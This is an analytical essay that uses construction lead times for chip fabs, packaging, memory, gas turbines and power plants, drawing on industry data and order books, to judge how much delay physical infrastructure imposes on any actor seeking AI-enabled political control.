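# Lead times for chip fabs, power plants and grid connections as a time buffer against AI-driven control

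## The claim that slow construction buys time

AI models run on specialised chips made in a small number of factories (fabs), and the largest data centres that hold these chips draw as much electricity as a small city. Fabs, power plants and grid connections often take years to build. The lead time of each is the time from the decision to build it to the day it works at useful scale. Some people take comfort from long lead times because they think that, however suddenly AI improves, nobody could use the improvement to gain political control before the necessary construction was finished.

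The argument runs in five steps.

1. AI work takes chips. An actor who wants more of it, or wants a stronger model, needs more chips.
2. Chips need fabs to make them, buildings to hold them and electricity to run them.
3. All of these take a long time to add, up to several years, and money cannot buy the time back.
4. So an actor who gains a sudden lead in AI must wait before using it on the scale of a whole country.
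5. During the wait, courts, legislatures and publics can notice what is happening and respond.

A time buffer is the period in which physical delays hold back an actor and others can still respond. It helps only if they do respond, so a parliament that takes no action during a three-year buffer gains nothing from it.

AI-driven control means political control exercised largely through AI systems, in surveillance, policing, administration or military force. A security service could use language models to scan every message on a national network and list the people organising a strike. A ministry could let software decide who gets a passport, a pension or a trading licence, and set it to reject members of the opposition. A general whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd could send AI-steered armed drones. These schemes probably need very different numbers of chips. The ministry's software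 might run on a few servers, while scanning a whole country's messages could occupy a large data centre.

### Measuring time, chips and power

Meta took about six months to add 10,000 Nvidia chips to its research cluster, according to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. A fab's lead time is harder to define. It could start when investors commit their money or when construction begins, and it could end at the first working chip or at full output. Permits and preparation alone can add years, so two honest estimates for the same fab may differ widely.

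The total lead time also depends on whether steps must follow one another. Suppose a data centre needs a hall, which takes twelve months, and a power line, which takes eighteen, and then three months to install the chips. Doing these in sequence takes 33 months, but building the hall and the line at the same time cuts the total to 21. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another, here the line and then the chips, is called the critical path, and adding workers to the hall would not bring the opening forward. If the line took only ten months, the hall would be the bottleneck and the centre would open after fifteen. Real projects fall somewhere between full sequence and full overlap. Epoch AI notes that developers build very large data centres in phases, which lets some work overlap, though they may hold back later buildings until the earlier ones have shown that the design works.

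Chips vary in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit can mislead because it is based on specifications on paper. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (November 2026), the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents would have missed a good part of the growth in agentic inference capacity.

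Data centre power is measured in gigawatts. A gigawatt is one billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. At the end of 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That capacity corresponds to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at a little over a kilowatt each. The power needed per H100-equivalent falls over time because newer chips do more calculations per watt. In both 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled while its computing capacity quadrupled. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing worldwide drew tens of gigawatts by mid-2026.

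A single year's production makes up most of the world's stock of AI chips, but only a small share of its houses or roads. If a stock multiplies by *g* in a year, the share less than a year old is 1 − 1/*g*, which is half when the stock doubles and two-thirds when it triples. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which implies that about 13 million of them were less than a year old.

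The installed base, meaning the chips, data centres and power supply already running, determines what an actor can do this month, but yearly additions determine who is ahead in three years. If the tripling continued, someone who seized every AI chip in the world and could never add another would hold a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. The pipeline is capacity already on order or under construction, which will arrive without any new decision. By You's estimate, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming installation takes three months, and the other four million were on their way.

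Finally, chips are used both for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs it. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. A would-be ruler who already has a capable model needs only inference, and the chips that trained a model can run many copies of it. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, quotes Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's estimate that the number is probably in the hundreds of thousands for a frontier system.

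### A hard floor or a handicap

The claim that slow construction buys time has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, lead times set a minimum that no actor can beat, whatever its money, authority or technology. In the weak version, lead times slow most actors and cost them money, but an exceptional actor may still finish sooner.

The strong version covers everybody, so a single exception refutes it. It must also state a minimum delay, because the delay helps a legislature only if it is longer than the legislature takes to react. A minimum of three weeks would be too short to help a constitutional court. The weak version can hold despite exceptions, but it offers less protection than it seems to. The actors most likely to beat a typical delay are those with the most money and authority, and a state trying to control its own population has a good deal of both.

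Slow construction would not guarantee a minimum delay before AI-driven control if an actor could bypass the lead times, shorten them, or gain control without new capacity.

Builders can bypass a delay by reaching the same capacity without the slow step. A company facing a long wait for a grid connection can put gas turbines beside its data centre. A chipmaker can fit new machines into an existing fab, which Epoch AI estimated takes about two years, compared with four to five for a new cutting-edge fab. By November 2026 the largest AI data centres were going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A year earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that a very large new power plant would take two to three years. Some data centre builders must therefore have found electricity elsewhere or arranged it well before they broke ground.

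Builders can shorten a delay by doing the same step faster. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, where a project of that kind typically takes one to two years. Colossus is a strong example of faster data centre construction, but it shows little about fabs, which are far more intricate. Epoch AI acknowledges that massive upfront spending, with enough political will behind it, could shorten schedules further, but that there is little evidence on how much time the extra money would save. Faster construction still takes time, so the question is how much of the delay remains.

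The third possibility is that existing chips are enough. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal gave Anthropic a data centre without adding to the world's supply of chips. A government could also rent capacity, or take it by decree, and would have few owners to deal with, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Better software also lets the same chips run more AI models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year for five years, though the estimate relies on measurements of training efficiency and assumes that inference efficiency has kept pace.

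The hard floor holds only if all three possibilities fail. If each had an independent 20% chance, the floor would have a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance of holding. The chances are surely not independent, because a rich and ruthless state that can do one of these things can probably do the others. That correlation raises the floor's chance of holding, but never above 80%.

### Who expects slowness, and who does not

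The optimists' case naturally starts with Epoch AI's essay on lead times, which estimates that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year of delay. But the essay is about commercial expansion. Part of the slowdown it predicts comes from investors waiting for returns on one expansion before funding the next, and a ruler who wants power does not need to wait for a profit.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect its large effects to take decades. They separate four stages: invention, when researchers find a new method such as the large language model; innovation, when companies build products on it; adoption, when a person or firm decides to use a product; and diffusion, when use spreads and organisations,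 laws and habits adapt. In their view, each stage has its own speed limit, and a sudden advance in invention does not speed up the others.

A good deal of history supports the claim that slow construction buys time. Factories drew little benefit from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only once owners had redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could lose millions of games without harming anyone. Self-driving cars, which can't learn by crashing millions of times, took more than two decades. Adoption is slower still where mistakes hurt people. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases on the wards.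 One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized.

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on AI use are out of date. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By September 2026 OpenAI had around a billion users, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of that year. That is fast by historical standards. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that wide use does not mean the economy has been reorganised, and that their argument holds however quickly the models improve. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they said that readers who had come to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood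 the thesis.

These arguments apply less to political control than they first appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, and the brakes they describe are mostly those of a law-abiding society, such as regulators, liability and customers who can leave. A hospital drops a tool that swamps its doctors with false alarms, but a secret police force that wants people frightened may not mind them. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about fifty kinds of software that make decisions about individuals, including predictions of criminal risk, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods with a handful of inputs. They offer this as evidence that modern AI spreads slowly, but it also shows that institutions can make consequential decisions about people with almost no computing power. The delays from construction and adoption can't simply be added together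 either, since a regime can retrain its police while the data centres are still being built. Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarianism among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology.

Researchers at Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, tend to doubt that slow construction buys much time. Tom Davidson estimates, according to 80,000 Hours, that once AI can do AI research, three years of progress would most likely happen in one. If efficiency triples each year, that would multiply the number of AI workers by 27, from 10 million to 270 million, within twelve months and without any new fabs. The process sustains itself only if doubling the research effort, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms; otherwise it dies out. Past data leave a good chance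 of either outcome. Many economists expect slower change, driven by chips and robots over five to twenty years, in which case construction times matter a great deal.

Forethought's researchers doubt that construction will stay slow. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses an "industrial explosion" in which AI and robots speed up construction, and why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in it. If they do, construction delays would buy the least time against the governments that people most want to hold back.

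## How long it takes to build a chip fab

An actor who cannot rent, buy or seize enough AI chips must have new ones made, and the factories that make them are running at full capacity. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. In April 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that he expected supply to stay very tight (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*).

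Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Over roughly three months, machines coat the wafer, print patterns on it and etch them, layer by layer, until it holds dozens or hundreds of chips. Chipmakers label each generation of the manufacturing process with a number in nanometres, which no longer measures any real part of the chip. Newer generations have smaller numbers. TSMC began volume production at 3 nanometres in late 2022 and at 2 nanometres in late 2025.

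### From bare land to working chips

A company building a fab must first find a suitable site. A modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The site should be away from motorways and railway lines, because vibration disturbs the machines, but within reach of an international airport, because most chips travel by air. The company must then obtain permits, including special ones for the hazardous chemicals and gases it will use. Exyte, an engineering company that designs and builds fabs, estimates that design and permits take 6 to 13 months in Taiwan and 14 to 20 months in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

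Builders then put up the shell, or outer building, and the cleanroom inside it, a sealed hall with filtered air that keeps dust off the wafers. According to Exyte, this takes 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States. A leading-edge fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work and 83,000 tons of steel. Its cleanroom may cover 40,000 square metres and hold 2,000 machines. Each machine needs around 50 connections to power, gases, water and other supplies, or about 100,000 for the whole fab.

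Chipmakers order their manufacturing machines, which they call tools, long before the cleanroom is ready. Tools make up over 80% of the cost of a fab, according to Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, so a company that orders early commits to most of that cost before construction starts or while the building is still a concrete frame.

Installing the tools takes much longer than delivering them. Wei said on 16 April 2026 that construction of TSMC's second fab in Arizona was complete. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October call, crews were by then moving in and installing tools, and TSMC expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027. On that schedule, getting from a finished building to volume production will take at least 14 months, even for a company that has made 3-nanometre chips for years.

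Part of that time goes on process qualification. Engineers run test wafers through the new tools, measure the results and adjust the settings until the chips are as reliable as those from an existing fab. They can check single steps quickly, but a fault that appears only in the finished chip takes about three months to detect, and confirming that a correction worked takes about another three. Spending more money does little to speed this up. Qualifying a process that no fab has run before takes longer. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), in July, Wei said the company would start risk production of its A14 process, the generation after 2 nanometres, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Risk production means making chips before the process has passed all its tests.

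Volume production marks the start of regular output for customers, when a fab may still be far below full capacity. During the yield ramp, the company adds tools, runs more wafers and raises the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Wei allows one to two years for this. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025 but brought in only 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third.

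| Step | Duration | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | 6–13 months in Taiwan, 14–20 in the US (Tom's Hardware) | Tool orders, early construction |
| Shell and cleanroom | 13 months in Taiwan, 24 in the US (Tom's Hardware) | Tool orders, the last of the design work |
| Tool orders | Often a year or more for the scarcest machines | Everything up to installation |
| Tool installation and process qualification | At least 14 months at TSMC's second Arizona fab (张) | Each other |
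| Yield ramp | 1–2 years (TSMC) | Installation of further tools |

Exyte's totals already assume that design and construction overlap. In the United States, design and permits can take 20 months, but construction starts in month 14, so up to six months of design work continues during construction. Without overlap, the American total would be up to 44 months instead of 38, and the Taiwanese total up to 26 instead of 19. A builder can save a little more time by finishing the cleanroom in sections and installing tools in one while crews complete the next. But each section must be finished before tools can enter it, test wafers can't run without tools, and engineers need wafers to learn how to raise the yield. These dependencies form the critical path. Tool orders become part of it only if the chipmaker places them too late.

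### Why Taiwan builds faster than the United States

VerWey used an industry database to measure the time from the start of construction to the start of production for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, a little under two years. Japan averaged 584 days, South Korea 620 and Taiwan 654. The Americas, where most of the fabs were in the United States, averaged 736, and only South-East Asia was slower.

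American builders also got slower. Their average construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. Taiwan built 27 fabs in each of those decades, and its average rose from 610 to 642 days. With so few American projects in the 2010s, one or two troubled ones could have raised the average considerably, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain a 38% increase.

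Larger fabs did not take much longer to build. Among those that could process at least 100,000 wafers a month, regional averages ranged from 655 to 731 days, close to the average for all fabs. A builder with more money could apparently get a much bigger fab in about the same time, so the extra money is more useful for gaining scale than for saving time.

VerWey's figures exclude expansions of existing fabs, which are common at Samsung and TSMC, and the months before construction starts. Exyte's figures, 19 months for Taiwan and 38 for the United States, run from design and permitting until the builder hands the finished facility to the chipmaker. They therefore include design and permitting time that VerWey excludes, but omit at least some of the work on tools and processes that VerWey includes. Going from an initial plan to producing chips in Taiwan takes longer than 19 months.

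In Exyte's comparison, Taiwanese builders finish a fab 19 months sooner than American builders. They break ground eight months earlier, in month 6 instead of month 14, and then take eleven fewer months to build. Permits and design therefore account for less than half of the gap. Even if an American company could skip both, its 24 months of construction would still exceed Taiwan's total of 19 months. Washington has exempted some fabs from federal environmental review, but such exemptions can only shorten the time before construction.

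Most of the difference comes from how people work on site. Taiwanese crews build around the clock, unlike American and European crews. Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive, says Taiwanese builders also know the job so well that they need fewer detailed drawings. If each worker does 170 hours a month, a fab that takes 35 million hours of labour needs about 8,600 workers to finish in 24 months and about 15,800 to finish in 13. Building faster therefore requires a country to have more workers available. Exyte expects the United States to need some 60,000 fab construction workers by the end of the decade, when several companies will be hiring at once. Exyte has a commercial interest, since it sells planning services that it says will speed up construction, but the labour shortage it describes matches what happened to TSMC in Arizona.

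TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. It began construction in 2021 and brought in the first tools in December 2022. In July 2023 it said production would slip to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it flew in experienced technicians from Taiwan. The fab reached volume production, using a 4-nanometre process, in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement and nearly two years after the first tools arrived.

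The second Arizona fab has not been any faster to build. TSMC announced it in December 2022, first aimed for 2026, later spoke of 2027 or 2028, and now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, about four years and eight months after the announcement. TSMC chose to take some of that time. When an analyst asked in July 2026 for a timetable for the company's next $100 billion of investment in Arizona, Wei replied that the schedule would depend on the market and on customers' demand, neither of which a ruler in a hurry would have to wait for.

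### TSMC's rule of thumb and its exceptions

On the April call, an analyst asked Wei about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. Wei answered that there were "no shortcuts" and that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. That adds up to three to five years to reach useful scale. Wei had reasons to stress the difficulty, because the question was about a possible rival and he had just used the same figure to explain why TSMC could not supply its customers sooner. But his estimate agrees with that of VerWey, who says a fab typically takes two to four years to build in any country. It also fits the first Arizona fab, which took roughly three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production.

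In July Wei gave a longer figure for a new process generation such as A14, saying that developing the process, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. These stages overlap a good deal, and by October 2026 TSMC was already preparing capacity for A14, before risk production had begun. A government hardly needs a new generation of chips to watch or police its own people, because current chips run capable models. The five to seven years matter far more to a company or country with no advanced process, which has to develop or license one before its fab can make anything useful.

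TSMC has quicker ways to make more chips. It is converting tools from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre work in existing fabs, and shifting orders between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. This probably takes less than the two years Epoch AI estimates for fitting new machines into an existing fab, because the building, the staff and many of the tools are already there.

The company's accounts indicate roughly how much such measures yield. The 3-nanometre process brought in 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026, when TSMC's total revenue was $35.9 billion, and 33% in the third, when the total was $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, 3-nanometre revenue rose by about 70% in six months. None of the three additional 3-nanometre fabs Wei announced in April had opened by then. Higher prices may explain some of the rise, in which case output grew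 by less than revenue, and some of the added output may have come from existing 3-nanometre lines that were still filling up. Even so, an actor with first claim on TSMC's output could have gained a lot within a year without anybody building a fab.

Converting tools adds a limited amount of AI output, because each converted tool stops making 5-nanometre chips, many of which are also for AI. Redirecting orders would also add a limited amount. Smartphone chips brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 68% for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI. If TSMC switched all its smartphone production to AI, high-performance output would rise by less than a third, and much of the smartphone capacity would be on older processes.

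A newly announced Taiwanese fab seems to contradict Wei's rule more directly. On 15 October 2026 TSMC said it would add another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and start volume production in the first half of 2028. Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, attributes the decision to strong customer demand. The time from announcement to volume production would be about 15 to 20 months, whereas Wei had given two to three years for building alone.

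The Tainan city government began preparing land, water, power and labour for the chip industry before generative AI appeared, according to its account in *台積電宣布臺南再蓋新廠 南市府：積極協助行政程序* (黃, 2026). It planned seven blocks of land around the science park where TSMC has its fabs, set aside industrial zones in them and obtained approval from the interior ministry. When TSMC's construction team visited at the end of 2025, the city was confident that it could hand over land within three months.

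The remaining legal steps took only about four months. Taiwan's science council confirmed on 11 February 2026 that the project fitted national investment policy. The city then completed the expropriation notices, compensation payments and reviews of landowners' claims, according to *展現「臺南速度」！台積電完成地上權簽約 半導體產業再添關鍵里程碑* (蔡, 2026). On 9 June TSMC signed a contract for a 50-year right to build on 22 plots, and it has since begun a 2-nanometre fab there.

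It is less certain that the newly announced 3-nanometre fab had a prepared site. The city says it was ready for TSMC's expansion, but it describes only the site for the 2-nanometre fab. TSMC may have kept space for the new fab in the existing cluster. Either way, a company with 20 plants in the area, an experienced workforce and a local government that clears land in advance can overlap or finish early much of the work that a newcomer would have to do in sequence.

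The 15 to 20 months also cover only the time until volume production. Adding Wei's one to two years for the ramp gives 27 to 44 months from announcement to useful scale. His rule implies 36 to 60 months. The fastest case is therefore perhaps a year shorter than the rule implies, but it still takes more than two years.

A fab's public announcement is a poor starting point for estimating how much time is left to act. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts about another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2027, 9 to 14 months later. TSMC must have begun the project well before Wei described it. A legislature that expected the usual three to five years from the announcement would have been missing most of the time it was counting on. Land deals and expropriation notices give earlier warning, but outsiders can learn little from them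 about what the fab will make or for whom.

### What can hold up a finished fab

A complete building with trained staff still cannot make AI chips without machines, packaging and memory, and the suppliers of each have their own lead times.

The scarcest machines are for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Shipping one takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML sold 40 to 55 a year from 2022 to 2024, and chipmakers commonly order a year or more ahead. If a large fab took 20 machines, a year's output would have equipped between two and three fabs worldwide.

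ASML can expand its production only slowly. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that ASML had announced the day before that it would enlarge its EUV capacity for 2028, so even a supplier with strong reasons to hurry was planning about two years ahead. TSMC said on the same call that it foresaw no bottleneck in its own expansion because it works with toolmakers well in advance. In October its finance chief repeated the point about advance planning but acknowledged that the supply of tools was tight. Such a shortage most affects buyers who have not already booked orders, which would include a sudden entrant.

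Advanced packaging comes after the wafer leaves the fab. An AI chip like those Nvidia sells consists of one or more large processors and several stacks of memory, mounted close together on a shared base so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC calls its main packaging method CoWoS. In July 2026 Wei said that tight packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed EMIB, a competing technology from Intel, because it would meet some of the demand. If a fab made processors for 100,000 AI chips a month and the packaging plants could handle only 60,000, then 40,000 processors a month would go into storage.

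TSMC is building packaging plants as well as fabs. It planned to spend $6 billion to $13 billion, or 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making (producing the stencils for lithography) and similar work. In July, officials broke ground on a 90-hectare extension to the science park at Chiayi, north of Tainan, that will mainly house TSMC's advanced packaging, according to TechNews' *嘉義科學園區二期基地正式動土，台積電先進封裝擴產進入新里程* (2026). TSMC already sells packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area, which will take up more packaging capacity per chip.

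While those processors sit in storage, the shortage of packaging slows everyone down. Once a new packaging line opens, though, their owner can turn them into working AI chips far faster than a fab could have made them, and the world's computing capacity would jump even though no new fab had opened.

High-bandwidth memory, the memory in those stacks, comes mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and from Micron in the United States. To expand, memory makers must also build cleanrooms, install tools and raise yields. They compete with processor designers for TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the bottom layer of some memory stacks. Judging by prices, supply is well short of demand. In July, Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin, though TSMC's own 67.7% was already very high for a manufacturer. By then, higher memory prices were reducing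 sales of cheaper phones and computers, so the AI industry was in effect outbidding other buyers for the factories' output.

An actor must therefore secure wafers, machines to process them, packaging and memory at the same time. This strengthens the case that a newcomer would face a long delay. It would delay a government with authority over companies that already have all four much less, because the government could have its own orders filled first.

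### Terafab, a newcomer's attempt

Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are setting up in Texas, will show how far money and haste can shorten the process for a builder with no chipmaking experience. Musk has already built one data centre, Colossus, unusually fast. By August 2026 the plan for Terafab was 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and an initial investment of $16.8 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*). Musk said it would be the largest building in the world (ABC News, *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory*, 2026).

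In the latest schedule, which Musk gave investors on 20 October 2026, Terafab aims to reach volume production by the third quarter of 2028. Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reports that he put "big error bars" on the date and called the schedule very aggressive. Terafab eventually aims to produce chips with a terawatt of computing power every year, at least ten times what all the world's AI computing drew in mid-2026.

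Volume production in the third quarter of 2028 would come a little over two years after April 2026, when Musk's plan was already public. That is within Wei's estimate of two to three years to build a fab, so the date is more plausible than the terawatt target. Terafab would then need Wei's one to two years of ramp-up, so it would not work at useful scale until late 2029 or 2030.

One leading-edge fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the structure. Musk's first $16.8 billion could pay for the structures of about three ordinary fabs, or for most of one fab with its tools. Terafab will need far more structures and tools than that to come close to its goal.

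Terafab's greatest difficulty is the manufacturing process. A chipmaker must carry out hundreds of steps on each wafer with almost no errors, whereas a data centre owner only installs finished chips. TSMC, with decades of practice, takes five to seven years to develop each new generation of its process. A newcomer starting from nothing in 2026 is very unlikely to develop a working process by 2028, however much it spends on construction. It could instead license a process from an established company or have such a company run the plant.

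Musk's companies may work with TSMC on Terafab. In October Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, and that several arrangements were possible as long as TSMC operated the factory. A deal on those terms might well produce chips on time, because TSMC would bring its process, its engineers and its standing with toolmakers. It would also give TSMC partial control of the output, so Musk could not use the fab entirely as he liked. If Terafab reaches volume production in 2028 with its own process and staff, Wei's claim that there are no shortcuts will be wrong for at least one well-funded newcomer.

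## How long it takes to add a power plant

Finished AI chips need electricity day and night, and an actor who cannot take it from existing customers needs somebody to build new plants.

A power plant developer has to obtain permits, buy equipment and build the plant. The slowest step for a gas plant is currently getting the equipment, while for a new reactor it is construction and for a solar farm it is often permitting. A plant that sells to the public also needs a grid connection, which has delays of its own.

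### Large gas plants

Data centre builders want gas more than any other source, because a gas plant runs at any hour, fits on a small site and can use existing pipelines. Burning gas drives a turbine, which turns a generator. Most large plants are "combined cycle", meaning they also use the turbine's hot exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine. This produces about 50% more power from the same fuel.

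Competitive Power Ventures began building the 1,250-megawatt Three Rivers gas plant in Illinois in August 2020 and opened it in July 2023. Its two very large gas turbines and their steam equipment produce enough power for a one-gigawatt data centre. Developers in the United States need an air pollution permit before they start construction. The Clean Air Act gives regulators a year to decide once the application is complete, but preparing the application takes months and opponents may sue. If turbines were readily available, a large gas plant would therefore take about four years, including one for the permit.

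Lead times for gas turbines have grown from two years just after the pandemic to five or more, according to Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). He put demand at over 100 gigawatts a year, compared with an average of 30 in the decade before the pandemic.

### Slot reservations and order books

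Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi in Japan. Each sells places in its production schedule years ahead. A customer who is ready to commit signs a firm order for a particular turbine. One who is still arranging permits or finance can sign a slot reservation agreement, paying to hold a place in a given year and converting it to an order later. Siemens Energy aims to convert its reservations within six to twelve months on average. Customers who withdraw usually lose the payment, but it may be small compared with the value of holding a place while turbines are scarce, so some reservations are probably for projects that nobody will build.

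GE Vernova (2026) reported on its July results call that it had 116 gigawatts under contract, with 53 in firm orders and 63 in reservations. Data centres accounted for about 20% of the total, and utilities and other traditional customers for the rest. In the previous quarter, the company had shipped 3 gigawatts and signed contracts for 20.

The total has repeatedly outgrown the company's forecasts. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported in October 2025 that GE Vernova expected to approach 70 gigawatts by December, but the company ended the year with 83. In its results of 28 October 2026, GE Vernova (2026) put the total at 122 gigawatts and raised its year-end forecast from 125 to at least 130. The company signed 52 gigawatts of new contracts in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Russian trade report *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026). Since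 the total rose by only 39 over that period, the company must have shipped about 13.

Siemens Energy had firm orders for about 60 gigawatts of gas turbines at the end of March 2026. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reports that the company's production was full until the 2028 financial year and that places for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. The company expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 gigawatts by the end of September. Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026) reports that firm orders had grown to 69 gigawatts by the end of June. Chief executive Christian Bruch gave the waiting time as about three years. At the 15 to 16 gigawatts the company expected to deliver in 2026, 69 gigawatts would take about four and a half years. Bruch's figure may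 still be right, because the company is expanding and some customers want late delivery, which leaves earlier places open.

Mitsubishi has a smaller order book than its rivals. Jaffe gives it as 35 gigawatts in one place and 32 in another, up from 23 in 2025. But Mitsubishi is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, so its production appears to be at least as full as theirs.

### How far the queue reaches

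GE Vernova has published enough to work out roughly when a new customer's turn would come. In July 2026 its factories reached a rate of 20 gigawatts a year. It plans to make 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If output stays at 20 in 2027 and reaches 27 in 2029, halfway between the planned figures, production from July 2026 adds up as follows:

- 10 gigawatts by the end of 2026
- 30 by the end of 2027
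- 54 by the end of 2028
- 81 by the end of 2029
- 111 by the end of 2030

The 116 gigawatts under contract in July would therefore fill the factories until about the end of 2030, with 5 gigawatts, or two months' work, left over. Changing the assumptions moves that date:

| Assumption | The 116 GW fill production until |
|---|---|
| Output grows as planned | February 2031 |
| Customers drop a quarter of the reservations | August 2030 |
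| Customers drop all the reservations | December 2028 |
| Output reaches 30 GW in 2028, two years early | November 2030 |
| A quarter of reservations drop and output reaches 30 GW in 2028 | May 2030 |
| Output stays at 20 GW | April 2032 |

Early expansion shortens the wait only a little, because it adds just 9 gigawatts in total over 2028 and 2029. Cancellations shorten it more, but even a large number of them would leave a newcomer waiting about four years. The wait would fall to two and a half years only if every reservation were cancelled, which could hardly happen unless demand for electricity collapsed.

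New contracts are pushing back the end of the queue. With 130 gigawatts under contract at the end of 2026, the same output plan would keep the factories busy until the end of 2031. The end of the queue would then have moved back ten months in half a year, so a customer who put off ordering over the summer would have its delivery delayed by more than the time it waited.

This calculation assumes that GE Vernova serves customers strictly in order, which it does not. In July the company said that 125 gigawatts would leave it "mostly sold out" through 2030, with more than half of its 2031 production sold. A few earlier places were therefore probably still open to a customer who could use exactly what was available. Customers can also avoid the queue by buying from smaller makers. Doosan Enerbility of South Korea has overtaken Siemens Energy in US gas turbine orders, according to ServerNews.

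### Why turbine makers expand cautiously

Turbine makers could afford to expand much faster than they do. GE Vernova spent a combined $1.4 billion on research and capital investment in the first half of 2026 and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. In October its board doubled the limit on share buybacks to $20 billion. Siemens Energy nearly doubled its free cash flow to €8.8 billion in the financial year that ended in September, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026), and announced an additional buyback of up to €9 billion.

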